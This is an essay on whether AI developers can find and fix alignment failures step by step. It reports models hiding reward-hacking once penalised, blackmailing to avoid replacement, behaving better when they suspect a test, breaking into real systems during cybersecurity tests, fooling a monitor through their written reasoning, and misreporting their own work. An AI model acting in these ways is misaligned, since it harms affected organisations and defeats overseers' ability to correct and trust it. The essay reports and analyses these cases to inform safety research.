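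According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and found faults in more than 10% of those it was using.

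The February rewind shows that the method can work on a visible fault. According to the proposal, the method will probably become unreliable for systems much better than people at reasoning, since they might evade audits in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be able to do much of the safety research.

### How the design loop fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people will probably survive if they can see alignment problems and fix them by iterative design. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where iterative design fails.

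Someone could accept this advice about where to focus their work and still expect iterative design to succeed. Suppose it has an 80% chance of working for alignment, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it works and 50% if it fails. The total risk is then 11.6%, and 86% of it comes from the less likely case, where iterative design fails.

A sudden jump in AI ability and an AI that deliberately deceives its builders were already familiar reasons why the loop might fail. Wentworth adds others that require neither.

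In one example, a software executive worried about errors pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on the company's dashboard. The programmers find that the easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting its errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer knows about it.

Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, does the same thing. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers of the kinds they like. This removes faults that the raters notice, but it can favour faults that they overlook. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a close parallel in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to. When they penalised it for writing this,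 it kept cheating but learned not to mention it.

Organisations often hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that nobody in the twentieth century could easily have wiped out humanity. More practically, the executive could ignore the dashboard and phone some customers. AI developers can likewise keep some tests out of training, so that training never rewards a model for passing them. This helps as long as developers don't keep adjusting the training until the results of those tests look good too.

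In the next example, someone gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. It works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans online without ever asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. People can, but testing the generator as a generator would not reveal this, and nobody can take the plans back once they are public.

Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord to show why people may not be able to rely on an AI to tell them which questions to ask. The lord's enemy is making gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and sulphur. An AI could warn the lord that the powder will explode, but if another AI said the enemy was performing a harmless ritual, the lord wouldn't know enough chemistry to tell which was right. He could try an experiment, but he would be mixing explosives on the advice of a machine he had no reason to trust. Modern developers are better placed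 than the lord only when they can test a warning in a small, contained experiment.

The last example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have confirmed the benefit, but the harm to people's brains took decades of widespread use to appear. If relying on AI slowly made people worse at judging for themselves, companies might replace their models many times before anyone noticed.

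The history of leaded petrol supports Wentworth's point less than it seems to. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. American motorists used leaded petrol for another half-century. People had some early feedback, but too few acted on it.

Wentworth also borrows an argument from Christiano about goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since it is easy to see whether Bob has changed his mind. Learning how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder to do by trial and error. If developers rewarded an AI for answers that people found helpful, it might learn to persuade people instead, and the developers might mistake this for help.

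### Whether iterative design could still succeed

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that all these problems are real but doubts that they make failure certain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he imagines an AI equivalent to about a thousand brilliant people working at high speed. Its developers have trained it to accept correction, and it does so in situations that resemble its training. They can read its reasoning, control how many copies are running and set traps for it. Harms asks whether a very careful team could improve such a system step by step until it accepted correction in every situation.

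Harms puts the chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project at 25%. The figure for deception and hidden problems is 50%, and for confusion about what the developers want, or how to measure it, 70%. The chance of avoiding all of these is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

These numbers are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes the dangers are independent. If the first two occurred only in cases where the third would have ruined the project anyway, the chance of success would be 30%. If the dangers rarely coincided, the chance could be close to zero. Harms thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless, so this is a defence of iterative design only against the claim that it cannot work.

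Much of the discussion under the post is about what an AI's good behaviour proves. A commenter objected that training can reward a model for writing that it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but can't reward it for actually doing so. Harms replied by comparing the AI to a pupil who passes algebra tests. The pupil might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but each new and harder test makes this less likely. A further comment answered that people who measure a convenient substitute usually aren't measuring what they think they are.

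Harms's comparison is sound when the pupil can't tell a test from ordinary work. A pupil who can tell can pass every supervised test and still behave differently when the teacher leaves the room.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given a random test and a random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

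Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the models and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was in a test.

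It is also harder to judge whether a correction has worked when a model can recognise tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop secretly breaking its instructions. The rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that these remarks made it less likely to misbehave. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

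A model that thinks it is in a test doesn't always behave better. In 2026 Anthropic gave models a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in each harmful run it had first concluded, correctly, that the computers or the people were fake. A developer would probably underestimate the danger in real use from the blackmail test alone, and might overestimate it from the hacking exercise alone. The hacking result still matters, because a model that excuses harm whenever it thinks nothing is real may one day be mistaken.

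### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitoring real use could make up for some weaknesses of tests. It often relies on the reasoning that models write before they act, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to audit and monitor models and investigate incidents is likely to change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published it.

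The institute followed this with measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026. It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

This weakens the hope that developers can learn from each generation how to align the next. It doesn't mean that current models are hiding bad goals, since a model that can conceal its reasoning may not tend to do so. But if a model can solve hard problems without showing its reasoning, developers learn less from finding no warning signs in it than they would have from the same result in an older model.

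### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. By the second day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

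In each test, a model had to break into an invented company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic mainly blamed this error for the incidents. It believed that the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the test. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped after concluding that its target was real.

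By September, Anthropic no longer believed much of this. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was a simulation. Researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were probably real at only about 1% of its steps. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that they might be real but was no more likely to stop. It mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about the harm it might do.

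The encouraging case also looked worse on closer inspection. When researchers reran the newest model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. The model may have stopped in the original run by luck, and that single run was the basis for some of the hope in the July report.

Anthropic's search had also missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, the company discovered a fourth break-in that had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

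None of Anthropic's pre-release checks had warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. As with Wentworth's generator, nobody had thought to ask about this, but here the mistake was survivable and the developers learned from it what to ask next time.

Monitoring had a weakness too. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But the monitor would probably have missed another model's break-in if that model hadn't written in its reasoning that it had caused harm.

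Anthropic introduced monitors that can stop a test while it is running, stricter rules for the outside companies that run tests, and checks before release that imitate the incidents. It also expanded the training that rewards a model for giving up when a task has no legitimate solution. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. That is a large improvement, but those rates are still unsafe, and a simulation may not predict how these models would behave on the real internet.

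To test a possible cause, the company also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer, calls such deliberately flawed models "a testing ground for iteration". They let researchers study how a failure arises without waiting for an accident.

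Earlier feedback had not prevented the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of the tasks that teach a model to respect limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

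These incidents involved both correction and luck. Anthropic investigated, publicly revised its explanation, and changed its training and monitoring. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find similar failures within days, whereas United Airlines' warning in 1974 never reached TWA's pilots. But Anthropic searched only because of that disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The January incident stayed hidden for about seven months. Fifteen outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install suspicious software to inspect it.

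The models were also fairly easy to investigate because they pursued their assigned task, worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. An AI with a goal of its own might have erased the records that Anthropic searched.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI caught its next problem earlier. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October.

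Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

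This is a clearer case of correction than the break-ins. The company found the faults in its own tests, before the public could use the model, and gave up a product that was nearly ready. Luck seems to have played a smaller part, although a model that was equally dishonest in real use might have passed if it had recognised the tests and behaved honestly during them.

The decision also depended on people being willing to act. OpenAI had already paused some work in August after finding that an earlier Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. No outside rule seems to have forced either decision, and a company that feared losing customers to a rival might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with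 a warning.

The faults themselves are less reassuring than the cancellation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained the earlier Astra model to respect safety restrictions more reliably and added monitoring to stop unauthorised activity. But the next version was worse at staying within what its users had authorised. The two problems aren't identical, but they are similar enough to suggest that a safety improvement in one model can be partly lost in its successor, even when the two are only months apart. Developers who rely on small steps would have to check at every step that earlier improvements still hold.

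A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). If OpenAI found out why the earlier model had become less honest and removed the cause, better test results are good evidence that the new model is safer. If OpenAI mainly adjusted the training until the tests stopped finding dishonesty, the results are much weaker evidence, for the same reason the software executive's dashboard was weak evidence.
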